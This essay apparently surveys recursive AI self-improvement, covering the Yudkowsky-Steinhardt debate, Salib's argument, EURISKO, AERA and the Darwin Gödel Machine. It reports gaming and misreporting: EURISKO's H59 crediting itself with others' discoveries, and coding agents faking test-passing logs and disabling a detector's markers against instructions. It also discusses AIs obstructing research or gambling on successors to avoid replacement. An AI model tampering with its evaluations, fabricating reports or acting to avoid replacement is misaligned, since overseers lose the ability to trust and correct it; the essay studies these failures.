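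In an earlier discussion of the argument, one critic expected the system to make many of the corrections itself. The fourth or tenth generation might repair a fault that the original designers had missed, so nobody could assume that a bug would last through a billion changes. The reply was that the bug might be in the code that decides which changes to make. There is no particular reason to expect a system that mislabels bugs to find that one, and it may add more. Another participant thought that self-correction would make a system more competent, but saw no reason why it would return the system to one particular goal.

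Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in the conversation with Steinhardt and Amodei, when they discussed an AI with a rule for learning from evidence what it should value. He thought that finding the right rule would be about 10% of the work. The other 90% would be building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working throughout self-improvement, since a later change could corrupt the rule too. Steinhardt asked why values would be more fragile than beliefs in such an AI, since a mistake about values would be much like any other mistaken belief.

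Yudkowsky answered that an AI can detect mistaken beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it has no such check on altered values. If it comes to believe that things fall upward, its predictions will fail, and the parts of it that still work can detect the error. If a change alters a tenth of its utility function, no observation will contradict the new values, so the AI will have no evidence that anything is wrong, even though the other nine-tenths of the function is intact.

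This is a good reason to expect that an AI won't repair its own goals, but it doesn't apply to people who keep a copy of the old version and can still switch the new one off. They can undo a corrupted goal if they notice it in time.

### The risks of proof

Suppose the designers are 99% sure that their axioms are true. If the axioms are the only source of error, there is about a 99% chance that a billion proved changes are all safe, because they all depend on the same assumptions. The numbers match those for the common flaw above, so the advantage comes from all the changes sharing one risk. Proof is one way to achieve that. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he wrote that a real solution might not use theorems, but only have "logic-like properties".

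He also limited the claim to the early stages, when the AI is rewriting code on a chip that behaves almost deterministically. Later versions may move to new hardware or need to prove things about people, which will require new axioms, each of which could be false. Over enough changes, the risk from new axioms can add up just as the risk from tests does.

Computers can also make random errors at any step. One commenter noted that even a theorem prover on current hardware has a far greater chance of error than the tiny probabilities under discussion. Yudkowsky's remedy was to prove that the program still works if any single instruction goes wrong. If each change has a 10⁻⁶ chance of a random error, and errors are independent, the chance of two errors in the same change is about 5 × 10⁻¹³, or 0.05% over a billion changes.

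### Whether statistics could do as well

Steinhardt asked why a statistical method with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would not be good enough. Yudkowsky replied that establishing such a figure would normally take about 10¹⁰⁰ trials. Even then, the trials would have to match the real world to the same precision.

He allowed an exception for some mathematical problems. Certain tests for prime numbers, for example, use random checks, and a theorem guarantees that every non-prime fails at least half of the possible checks. A non-prime therefore has less than a 10⁻¹¹ chance of passing 37 of them, so 37 trials can give as much confidence as hundreds of billions would without the theorem. No such theorem exists for corrupted goals, which might show up in only one situation in a trillion.

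Steinhardt thought it unimaginative to assume that nobody could find a useful statistical structure in self-modification. If the problem had no structure, he said, nobody could prove anything about it either. He also pointed out that some quantities are easy to measure with extreme confidence. For example, about 1.2 million independent samples are enough to estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, with less than a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a larger error. That is very useful for comparing average performance, but not for checking a failure rate of 10⁻¹¹, which is a billion times smaller than the 0.01 margin of error.

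Yudkowsky finally said that he would accept such a guarantee from any source if its assumptions were true. By then the two mostly disagreed about whether anyone could find true assumptions strong enough to support a statistical guarantee.

### The martingale proposal

In the comments under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Steinhardt suggested using a martingale, a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a series of fair bets. Steinhardt's idea was to balance every step toward failure with a step away from it, so that the total risk could stay bounded even with some randomness at every step.

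Fallenstein worked out what this would mean. Picture a civilization that wants to survive forever and controls a share X of the universe's resources, where X lies between 0 and 1. If X ever reaches 0, it stays there. Suppose the civilization finds a strategy under which X never falls in expectation:

1. Given what the civilization knows now, the expected value of X at any later time is at least its present value.
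2. X is never more than 1, so its expected value can't exceed the probability that it is above 0.
3. The probability that X is above 0 at any later time is therefore at least the present value of X.
4. Since 0 is permanent, the chance that X never reaches 0 is also at least its present value.

For an AI, X would be a measure of quality that reaches 0 exactly when there is a catastrophe. An AI that starts at 0.99 and meets the condition has at least a 99% chance of never having a catastrophe. Steinhardt added that a quantity that may rise but never falls in expectation is correctly called a submartingale.

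Fallenstein objected that this mostly restates the problem. The condition rules out a fixed risk at every step, but provides no method for avoiding one. A short calculation supports the objection. Suppose X starts at 0.99 and each change has a 10⁻⁶ chance of sending it to 0. To meet the condition, X has to rise slightly after every successful change, reaching its maximum of 1 after about 10,000 changes. Any risk after that breaks the condition. An AI can therefore meet the condition forever only if the risks shrink fast enough to have a small total, as in Sinick's series.

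Steinhardt thought restating the problem was useful because it suggests how an agent might act. The agent could take a risk only when it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks by at least as much. A single formula would combine the danger to humanity with what the agent knows about the world and human wishes, and the agent would act only if it didn't expect the total danger to rise. A related approach sets an error budget, which is the total permitted chance of ever accepting a bad change, and divides it among all the changes.

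The proposal needs the agent's expectations to be accurate, as Steinhardt recognized when he asked for well-calibrated probabilities. Small errors in those expectations can add up over many changes, just as small risks of disaster can. Suppose the agent thinks X is holding steady, but each change lowers its expected value by one part in a million. After a billion changes, the chance of survival that the theorem guarantees has shrunk by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent may still survive, but the theorem no longer gives it any reason to expect to.

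### What happens when circumstances change

Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't see where the martingale idea's basic guarantees would come from. He thought ordinary tests could not supply them because of the earlier objection that test results may not carry over to new circumstances.

In Open Philanthropy's transcript, he says he trusts statistical guarantees within limits. If 1,000 random draws from a barrel are all good, he is happy to bet on the next draw from the same barrel. But a real-world run after 10,000 simulated runs is not a draw from the same barrel. A superintelligent system would also be able to do things that no earlier version could, so its designers could not have tested those abilities beforehand.

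His example was an AI that makes people happy because that is its only way to make them smile. Its programmers watch it succeed 10,000 times and conclude that it wants people to be happy. Then it becomes powerful enough to make smiling faces directly, and it covers everything with them.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausible. Steinhardt said that the world changes all the time, and that a system that can't cope with change will fail long before it becomes superintelligent. Amodei suspected that many potentially dangerous AIs would first make some crippling mistake about how the world works. Yudkowsky answered that the AI in his example makes no mistake about the world, but its programmers misunderstood its goal. The AI can tell a happy person from a smiling face, and it gets exactly what it wants both before and after the change.

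Yudkowsky's argument about goals is the stronger one. Coping with everyday surprises is evidence that a system is competent but not that it has the right goal, since a competent system with the wrong goal would cope with them too. However, his example doesn't show that proof would do better. To prove that the AI's goal is happiness rather than smiles, someone would have to define happiness exactly, and a wrong definition would produce the same kind of disaster.

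The two sides were also closer than they sounded. Luke Muehlhauser, who was there with Yudkowsky, compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove things about others and add spare hardware in case of faults. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that reasons about the outside world with probabilities rather than proofs, but whose core process for approving self-modifications is as dependable as a theorem prover.

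### The emulated human

To find out exactly where they disagreed, Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a whole-brain emulation of himself, a computer copy of his brain detailed enough to think as he does. The copy wants to become superintelligent and keep its values so that it can save the world. It sets out to make billions of mostly small changes to itself, using careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe.

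Fallenstein expected the copy either to fail, ending up with very different values or ceasing to function, or to stop long before the billionth change. It would stop if it thought hard about how much confidence each change requires and saw that ordinary reasoning can't provide it. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew of for the copy to get that confidence for most of the changes. Fallenstein would have considered the Löbian obstacle less important if given a convincing case that the copy could succeed without formal proof.

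Steinhardt didn't offer one. He said the thought experiment missed his main point, which was that human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem. Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely that some more human-like form of reasoning would be safe enough for self-modification, and doubted that researchers would find it by accident.

Besides failing or stopping, the copy could keep unmodified versions of itself to review each change and let them restore an earlier version. It could also begin with a few changes that are easy to check, such as faster access to reference works, and use what it gains to judge the next ones. Neither plan guarantees success, because the reviewers have the same blind spots as the original and may not understand a version much smarter than themselves. But Fallenstein's prediction of failure assumes that the risk per change stays too high, and both plans could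 lower it.

### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

An AI that understood the danger might stop, as Fallenstein thought a careful emulation would. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many AIs would decline to improve themselves for this kind of reason. The usual view is that AIs would improve themselves, because more intelligence makes almost any goal easier to achieve. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes this view: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

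Salib starts from the claim that a more capable successor with different goals would threaten the AI that made it, just as it would threaten people. Copying the AI's goal into the successor does not always remove the threat. Suppose training rewards the AI for each paper clip that it makes itself. A successor with a copy of that reward gets credit only for its own paper clips, so the two compete for metal.

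The AI could make both versions depend on one shared reward, but this may fail too, because an AI doesn't always learn to want what its training rewards. If the reward is for making paper clips, the first version may have learned to value bending metal, because that earned rewards. If the successor finds that casting is faster, it may learn to value casting instead. It would then make more paper clips, but without bending metal, which is what the first version values.

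Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to collect keys and open chests. It was rewarded only for opening chests, but in training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it open more chests. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Goals learned in this way are spread over billions of parameters that nobody can yet interpret, so an AI would have trouble finding its own goals to copy them.

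Some readers asked whether an AI that edits its own code is creating a rival. Salib, posting online as petersalib, replied that the edited version might not share the original's goals, and if it didn't, it would not want to change back. Yudkowsky's argument treats a corrupted goal as permanent for the same reason, but here it is the AI that has to worry about the corruption.

If an AI can recognize the danger before it can give a successor its own goals, it will stop improving itself until it can pass those goals on. If it learns to pass them on first, it has no reason to stop. Salib expects AIs to recognize the danger first, because most people can understand it, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody knows how to control what a more capable AI will want. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time near human ability, "at least if AIs have their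 way". Continued progress would not refute this prediction, because people could keep improving AI themselves.

The argument has a gap, because an AI that stays as it is also takes a risk. Salib notes that people will probably stop running an AI once they have a better one. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of achieving its goal if it doesn't change, while a successor would have a 50% chance of keeping the goal and, if it did, an 80% chance of achieving it. Creating the successor would raise the chance that the goal is achieved from 10% to 40%, even though the successor is as likely as not to lose the goal. Salib thinks the prospect of replacement would lead AIs to obstruct human research, but it could equally lead them to gamble on a successor.

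Some improvements are also much safer than others. Critics of the paper gave the examples of faster hardware and of algorithms that an AI could prove correct. Salib accepts that better hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, though he thinks people would have a good chance of noticing the work, and that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities.

An AI's reluctance to improve itself matters only if the AI decides whether to do so. The coding agent in Sakana AI's Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, proposes edits because the surrounding program prompts it to. Salib's argument does not cover tools with no model of their own goals, and he warns that people could use such tools to improve AI. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could explain the argument, which Salib offers as evidence that AIs can understand the danger. But a model that can explain why self-improvement is risky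 may still improve itself when asked.

Small chances can also add up across many AIs, even if each one probably declines to improve itself. If 100 AIs each have a 95% chance of declining, and they decide independently, the chance that all decline is only about 0.6%. Salib answers that the first AIs able to improve themselves will be few, and that they may cooperate better than people do because they can inspect one another's code. Some may be exact copies, and so can predict what the others will do. But copies also share their mistakes, so if one wrongly concludes that a change is safe, the rest probably will too.

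## Heuristic search for better heuristics

Yudkowsky's argument concerns an AI that finds perhaps a billion changes worth making to itself, but the first programs built to improve their own methods stopped finding good changes after a while. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote the best known of these programs, AM and EURISKO. Both used heuristics to choose what to try and kept what turned out well.

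### AM

Lenat (1976) presented AM, a program that did elementary mathematical research. It started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and 243 heuristics. One heuristic was to find examples of any new concept. Another was to try a more general version of a concept that has few examples. AM kept its possible tasks on an agenda of promising questions (Lenat and Harris, 1977) and worked on the most promising one first.

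*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, by the journalist Johnson (1984), describes how AM got from sets to arithmetic this way. The union of sets led to addition, and addition to multiplication. A heuristic about inverses led from multiplication to divisors, and one about extreme cases led to numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. AM then proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew all this, but Lenat hadn't put it into the program.

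At first, 62.5% of AM's new concepts were worthwhile. After about 200 discoveries the rate fell below 10%, and AM began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers. He wrote some new ones by hand, and the rate rose slightly.

Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982) describes the general difficulty. A program can form useful heuristics only if it can gather data about its subject, the subject doesn't change abruptly, and any gradual change is slow enough for a heuristic to stay useful for a while. AM's discoveries undermined the last condition, because each one changed the subject its heuristics had to deal with.

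### How EURISKO worked

Lenat's remedy was to let the program look for new heuristics as well. *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stores almost everything it knows in units, which are records with named slots. The unit for an energy gun in a war game, for example, has slots for the weapon categories it belongs to, the damage it does and who created the unit. A heuristic is also a unit, with slots for its conditions and actions, so a rule for generalizing concepts can generalize other heuristics, or even itself.

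Most units also have a worth score between 0 and 1,000, which changes with experience. The energy gun's score started at 500 and fell to 100 after many simulated battles showed that cheap armour made ships immune to it.

EURISKO worked in three nested loops. It chose a broad topic, such as games or number theory, and worked on it for minutes to days. Within the topic, it chose a task from the topic's agenda, and within the task, it chose relevant heuristics and ran them. It then recorded the results and the time taken. If a task failed, EURISKO usually put it back on the agenda along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time. Heuristics proposed changes, evaluated the results and discarded unpromising ideas.

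### One heuristic from creation to removal

Lenat describes what happened to a variant of one heuristic, H12. EURISKO had used H12 many times. Another heuristic was to generalize any operation that had often succeeded, so EURISKO added the task of generalizing H12 to its agenda.

Each heuristic had a quick preliminary test of whether it might be relevant, followed by a slower test of whether it was. H12's preliminary test joined several conditions with AND. When the task came up, EURISKO replaced AND with OR and saved the result as a new heuristic, H12′.

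In use, H12′ passed the preliminary test much more often than H12, but it passed the second test no more often. The preliminary test didn't run noticeably faster either, so the change had gained nothing. EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake:

- never replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions
- never generalize a heuristic's preliminary test
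- never change the main connective in a slot.

Most of these were bound to be too general, since EURISKO had derived them from a single failure. It therefore gave each one only some chance of being followed and recorded how well each worked. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent. This is an example of what Good called type II learning, because the failure changed the procedure that makes changes.

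### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship has about 50 design parameters with roughly 10 possible values each, so there are about 10⁵⁰ possible ships. Lenat added 146 units describing the game and supplied a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships.

EURISKO varied the fleets and simulated battles between them. After each battle, it compared the winner with the loser and proposed several rules, any of which could explain the result. It checked these rules against past battles. If more than one rule fit, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, then simulated battles between them. According to Johnson, EURISKO ran some 10,000 battles in all.

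One rule EURISKO found was that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. Its final fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. The fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a losing fleet and the enemy could not destroy it.

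Most other entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought roughly 20 large ships with huge guns. In a typical battle, EURISKO's fleet destroyed all of them and lost about half its own ships. EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of its designs useless, but its more general heuristics still applied and it won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983.

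Lenat had a large part in these wins. About every 12 hours of computing time, he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. He gives no comparison with a run without his intervention, so the wins are evidence for a person and a program working together, with the person doing part of the evaluation.

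Many of EURISKO's discoveries were also loopholes in the rules. For example, when a shot hit a ship's crew, the number of crew fell to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat welcomed such finds because he wanted to win the game, and he expected few of them to apply to real navies. But the same process would exploit errors in any simulator, including one that designers wanted to use as a guide to the real world.

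### A heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

Soon after EURISKO began creating heuristics, one of them, H59, reached a worth of almost 999. Lenat examined it and at first couldn't see why it was rated so highly. He then found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Its worth rose with each conjecture, though it had contributed to none of them.

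Johnson wrote that the heuristic had in effect "learned how to cheat". This required no intent to deceive, because EURISKO gave a high worth to heuristics that it credited with good discoveries, and a rule could earn that worth more easily by altering the credits than by making discoveries.

Lenat found this kind of fault hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and could alter any safeguard he added. He eventually prevented the program from modifying a small part of the code. Critics of self-correction had worried about a fault in the code that decides which changes to keep, and H59 produced one in a working system. EURISKO did not repair the fault, which a person discovered by investigating a suspiciously high score.

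Another heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. The rule was itself machine-made, and by luck, as Lenat acknowledged, EURISKO deleted it among the first, which ended the problem.

EURISKO had little success rewriting its own program. Lenat had stored its control procedure in units so that EURISKO could improve it, but every attempt caused bugs. In other experiments, EURISKO found that a fast test for equality could sometimes replace a slower one. It made this replacement in various places in its own code, where a few of the changes were improvements but most were errors. Lenat compared a large program to an unstable equilibrium of thousands of parts, in which a random change will probably break something.

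### Why the same changes failed on heuristics

When Lenat began work on EURISKO in 1976, he expected that AM could explore heuristics like any other subject. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), report that this proved much harder than expected, and that trying to understand why showed them how much depends on how a program represents knowledge.

AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets checked that something was a set and that each of its members was also a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Such changes often worked because Lisp has close ties to mathematics, and many mathematical ideas are very short when written in it. AM was searching through short Lisp programs, and Lenat later thought it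 looked like a fluke that so many of them were good mathematics.

Heuristics have no such relationship with Lisp. In the early versions, each heuristic had only two main slots, IF and THEN, and some of these held more than a page of code. When the program made the same kinds of changes to this code, the new heuristics were almost always useless or harmful.

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) uses an example about chemical spills to show how a small change to a rule can go wrong. Suppose an expert system has three rules, recommending lime for spills of sulphuric acid, acetic acid and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, the program might replace "lime" with "lye" in every rule. This works for acetic and hydrochloric acid, because the lime only has to neutralize them. With sulphuric acid, lime also forms an insoluble compound that settles out, while the compound that lye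 forms stays dissolved. The rules don't include these reasons for using lime, so the program has no way to identify which substitution will fail.

Lenat solved this by dividing the code among dozens of more specific slots. Many heuristics, for instance, printed something as their last step, so he gave that step its own slot. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same kinds of changes began to produce good heuristics much more often. EURISKO needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

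Representation is an obstacle to self-improvement because it determines how many of the proposed changes are worth testing. Even a strict acceptance rule can't make up for a lack of good proposals. In EURISKO's work on chip design, about one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device. Lenat thought a rate of one in a billion would have made the task hopeless for machines of the 1980s.

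The problem also gets worse as the system grows. AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page as it built new concepts from old ones, and its changes succeeded less and less often. To keep improving, such a system has to revise the language in which it writes its changes. EURISKO could do some of this. For example, when its list of a chip's parts became too long, it split the list into separate slots for gates, wires and other components. But it rarely created new slots, and Lenat and his colleagues did much of the work on the language themselves over six years.

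### Discoveries that the program can use again

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ken Haase rebuilt Lenat's programs as a new program called Cyrano. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) argues that a discovery program needs what he calls closure, the ability to build new concepts from those it has already created. Otherwise it can make only a limited number of combinations from its starting concepts.

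Lenat's main example is how AM found numbers. AM had one test for whether two lists are equal and another for whether they have the same size. A heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same size equal. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so that both (A, B, C) and (X, Y, Z) became (T, T, T). Lenat called these strings of Ts "numbers".

This was AM's route from sets to arithmetic, but CANONIZE never worked again. It could detect only a few simple differences between lists, such as a changed or missing element, and a row of identical Ts had no further structure to work on. The idea that (T, T, T) stands for all collections of three things was also Lenat's interpretation and was not in the program.

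Cyrano instead created the class of all lists with three elements as a full concept. Haase expected that it could then group such classes into larger ones, as mathematicians do when they sort whole numbers by their remainder after division. In 1987 he had not yet seen it do so, and he still had no good way to choose among the many new concepts this method allows. His explanation of why AM stopped is therefore more convincing than his evidence that closure would have kept it going.

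Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find the causes of its successes and failures. Haase thought Lenat was unusual in going back to explain AM's problems at all. Both men wanted more such analysis, which is important for self-improvement because a single impressive run provides little evidence of how long a program can keep improving.

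### Whether self-improving programs always run out of steam

By the 2000s many researchers believed that no program could keep improving itself without limit, and they called the hope for such a program the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007) examined this belief in *Self-improving AI* and noted that critics most often cited AM and EURISKO, ironically because these programs had come closest to the kind of learning people wanted.

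Hall asked whether a learner above some level of ability can improve indefinitely. He called this "universality", by analogy with computers, since any machine that passes a fairly low threshold can compute whatever any other can, given enough time and memory. A faster machine does not remove a program's limit, but only lets the program reach it sooner. People might also create an AI as intelligent as themselves even if neither they nor the AI could improve much further.

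He gives three arguments that no such level exists:

- Animals learn, but only up to a clear ceiling. A chimpanzee will never build an artificial chimpanzee, and people may have a ceiling too.
- Decades of attempts to build an open-ended learning program have failed.
- Every learner needs some bias about which patterns to expect. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, while a weak one makes it too slow to be useful.

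On the other side, Hall points to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which finds any regularity in any data. No computer can carry it out exactly, but there seems to be no barrier to ever better approximations. He also argues that evolution should have stopped at single-celled life if growing complexity always defeated search. It continued because small genetic changes often lead to workable changes, even in very complex animals. EURISKO's heuristics lacked this property until Lenat divided them into small slots.

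Hall's favourite argument is that a scientific community can search among biases, which answers the third objection. A single researcher may get stuck in one way of thinking, but others start from different assumptions, and eventually someone finds a better approach. Hall concluded that science is an example of universality, and that a group of AIs as capable as research scientists could improve without limit.

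A few centuries of scientific progress can't show that science has no limit, so this conclusion is too strong. But they do show that a learning system need not stall where AM did. Science has advantages AM lacked, such as a steady supply of new people, instruments and experimental results.

Hall expected any rapid self-improvement to be slow to arrive, partly because he thought early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. That prediction about their jobs now looks wrong, since language models became useful programmers early on and gave self-improving systems a new source of proposals.

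### AERA

A system can also keep improving by using its failures to find where it needs new knowledge. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. AERA adds and removes small pieces of knowledge as it works, rather than searching for rewrites of its own code as a Gödel machine does. Its behaviour is not claimed to be optimal.

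Each piece is a causal model that links two patterns. For example, a model might link an object's position x and speed v to its position x + vt after a time t. AERA uses the same model for both prediction and planning. When incoming data match the first pattern, it predicts the second, and when it has a goal that matches the second, it makes the first a subgoal.

AERA treats the success or failure of each prediction and goal as new data, like input from a camera. It builds new models when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly. If the moving object hits a wall, for example, the prediction about its position fails, and AERA can look for a model that takes the wall into account. It runs reliable models more often and discards those whose performance becomes too poor.

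Nivel and colleagues keep AERA's models small so that adding or replacing one has little effect on the rest of the system. Lenat had divided EURISKO's heuristics into small pieces for a related reason. AERA can also hold models that contradict each other, which would make a reasoner that relied on proof useless. Each model has only a degree of reliability. AERA gives most of its limited computing time to the goals and predictions that seem most valuable at the moment.

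AERA can change only part of itself. It starts from a small "seed" of code that includes its top-level goals, and it can't rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because doing so might let it escape its designers' constraints. The central program that runs its models is also fixed. These restrictions were part of AERA's design from the start, whereas EURISKO had no protected code until H59 tampered with the scores.

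A prototype learned to hold real-time conversations with people, using more than one channel of communication, by observing such conversations. The task is much less tidy than set theory or a war game. The prototype's success shows that a system can acquire a complex skill by building models from experience, although learning a skill is not in itself recursive self-improvement.

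## Language-model agents that rewrite their own programs

EURISKO's attempts to rewrite its own control program only caused bugs. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and code, can often propose working edits to ordinary software. A coding agent combines such a model with a scaffold, the program that supplies the model's prompts, tools and working procedure. Because the scaffold is code, the agent can edit it.

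In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeatedly rewrites its own program, relying on test results instead of the Gödel machine's proofs. They think proof is infeasible even for modest changes. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic. It had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system put this agent in an archive and then repeated four steps:

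1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and describes one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
3. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
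4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the fraction of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working children. An agent with no working children has a weight of about 0.047 if it solves 20% of its tasks and 0.5 if it solves 50%. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be picked.

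A child can stay in the archive without beating its parent. Its score affects only how often it becomes a parent, so the acceptance rule is much looser than the chess programmer's match. Even so, only about half of the children in the SWE-bench run could still edit code.

The language model stayed fixed, so the system improved only its scaffold. It also couldn't change the tests, the rules for picking parents or the instructions for diagnosing failures.

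### What the machine achieved

SWE-bench consists of reported problems in real Python projects, and an agent solves one by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system's developers measured these scores themselves.

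A competent programmer might have made the same changes. For example, later agents could view part of a file and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task, asked a model to choose the best one, and took earlier attempts into account when making new ones.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from those above.

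| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points even when the first agent wrote every change, so that the improved agents never helped make further improvements. Letting each agent modify itself added another 11 points. Most of the gain therefore came from an ordinary search for better scaffolds, and about a third depended on self-improvement.

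The archive made a bigger difference, because without it one bad change made every later improvement harder. The search could use the archive to return to an older agent or continue from one that looked worse at first. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

Some of the measured gain may be luck. On 200 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and picking the best of dozens of agents favors lucky scores, as it does for the chess programmer who tests 100 worthless weights. *RRSI* (2026) describes this general pattern: a system proposes scaffolds, scores them on a limited number of noisy runs and keeps the best, often using the same tasks each time. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full Polyglot run three times and got an average of 40.7% on the sample, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the rise was not just luck.

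Tests on tasks and models that played no part in the search are better evidence of real improvement:

- The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the first agent.
- With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, the same agent solved 59.5% of its SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent solved 19.0%.
- The agent developed on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini gained little from its new scaffold when it used either Claude model. Its scores were 33.3% and 36.8%, against 32.0% and 35.6% for the first agent.

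Zhang and colleagues count the last result as evidence that the improvements carry over between models. A gain of just over one point is weak support for that, and the Polyglot scaffold may have mostly made up for o3-mini's weaknesses.

### Satisfying the evaluator without doing the task

The agents sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool they had never run. Sakana AI describes an agent that produced a false record of its code passing a set of tests. The record became part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent went on as if the tests had passed.

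Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to stop inventing tool use. They had the agent's program add markers to the record whenever it really used a tool, and a detector looked for those markers in text that the model had written itself. Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding invented tool use and for using real tools throughout. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 with changes that did reduce the problem. Another reached 2.0 after two modifications because it had stopped the program from adding the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing although the problem remained.

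This resembles the EURISKO heuristic that added its name to other heuristics' discoveries. A rule that keeps whatever scores best would have kept the false solution over the real one, and more testing with the same detector would have produced the same wrong result.

People found the fault by reading the changes preserved in the archive. Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding the code wasn't enough, because the agents could still alter the records the detector relied on. It is safe to accept a change based on a test only if the change can't affect the test or the evidence it uses.

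Tests can also be wrong without any interference. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench from which people had removed tasks that looked unsolvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. This means at least 16% of the full set is faulty. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

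These faults don't easily explain the rise from 20.0% to 50.0%, because the same model took the same kind of test before and after. But they do affect which changes look like improvements. A faulty test can penalize an agent for a correct solution, and a scaffold that helps a model recall a solution it has already seen can look like one that helps it solve new problems.

### Testing the ability to make the next version

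A different objection applies even to perfect tests. In a 2009 online discussion of EURISKO, someone suggested that an AI could try its next version on a virtual machine, a simulated computer, before switching to it. A critic replied that the most important thing to test in version N+1 is its ability to create version N+2. To test that, N+1 has to create N+2, and someone then has to test whether N+2 can create a good N+3, and so on without end.

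The defender answered that the endless series isn't necessary, because skill at one task is a good guide to skill at similar ones. Version N could have version N+1 write other programs that would be hard for N to write but that N could check. If N+1 writes them well, it can probably write its own successor well too.

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that a coding agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at changing itself, since changing itself is a programming task. This assumption is empirical, and the comparison in which the first agent wrote every change gives it some support. But being good at fixing bugs in other people's software might not make an agent good at deciding how to improve its own scaffold.

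### Judging an agent by its descendants

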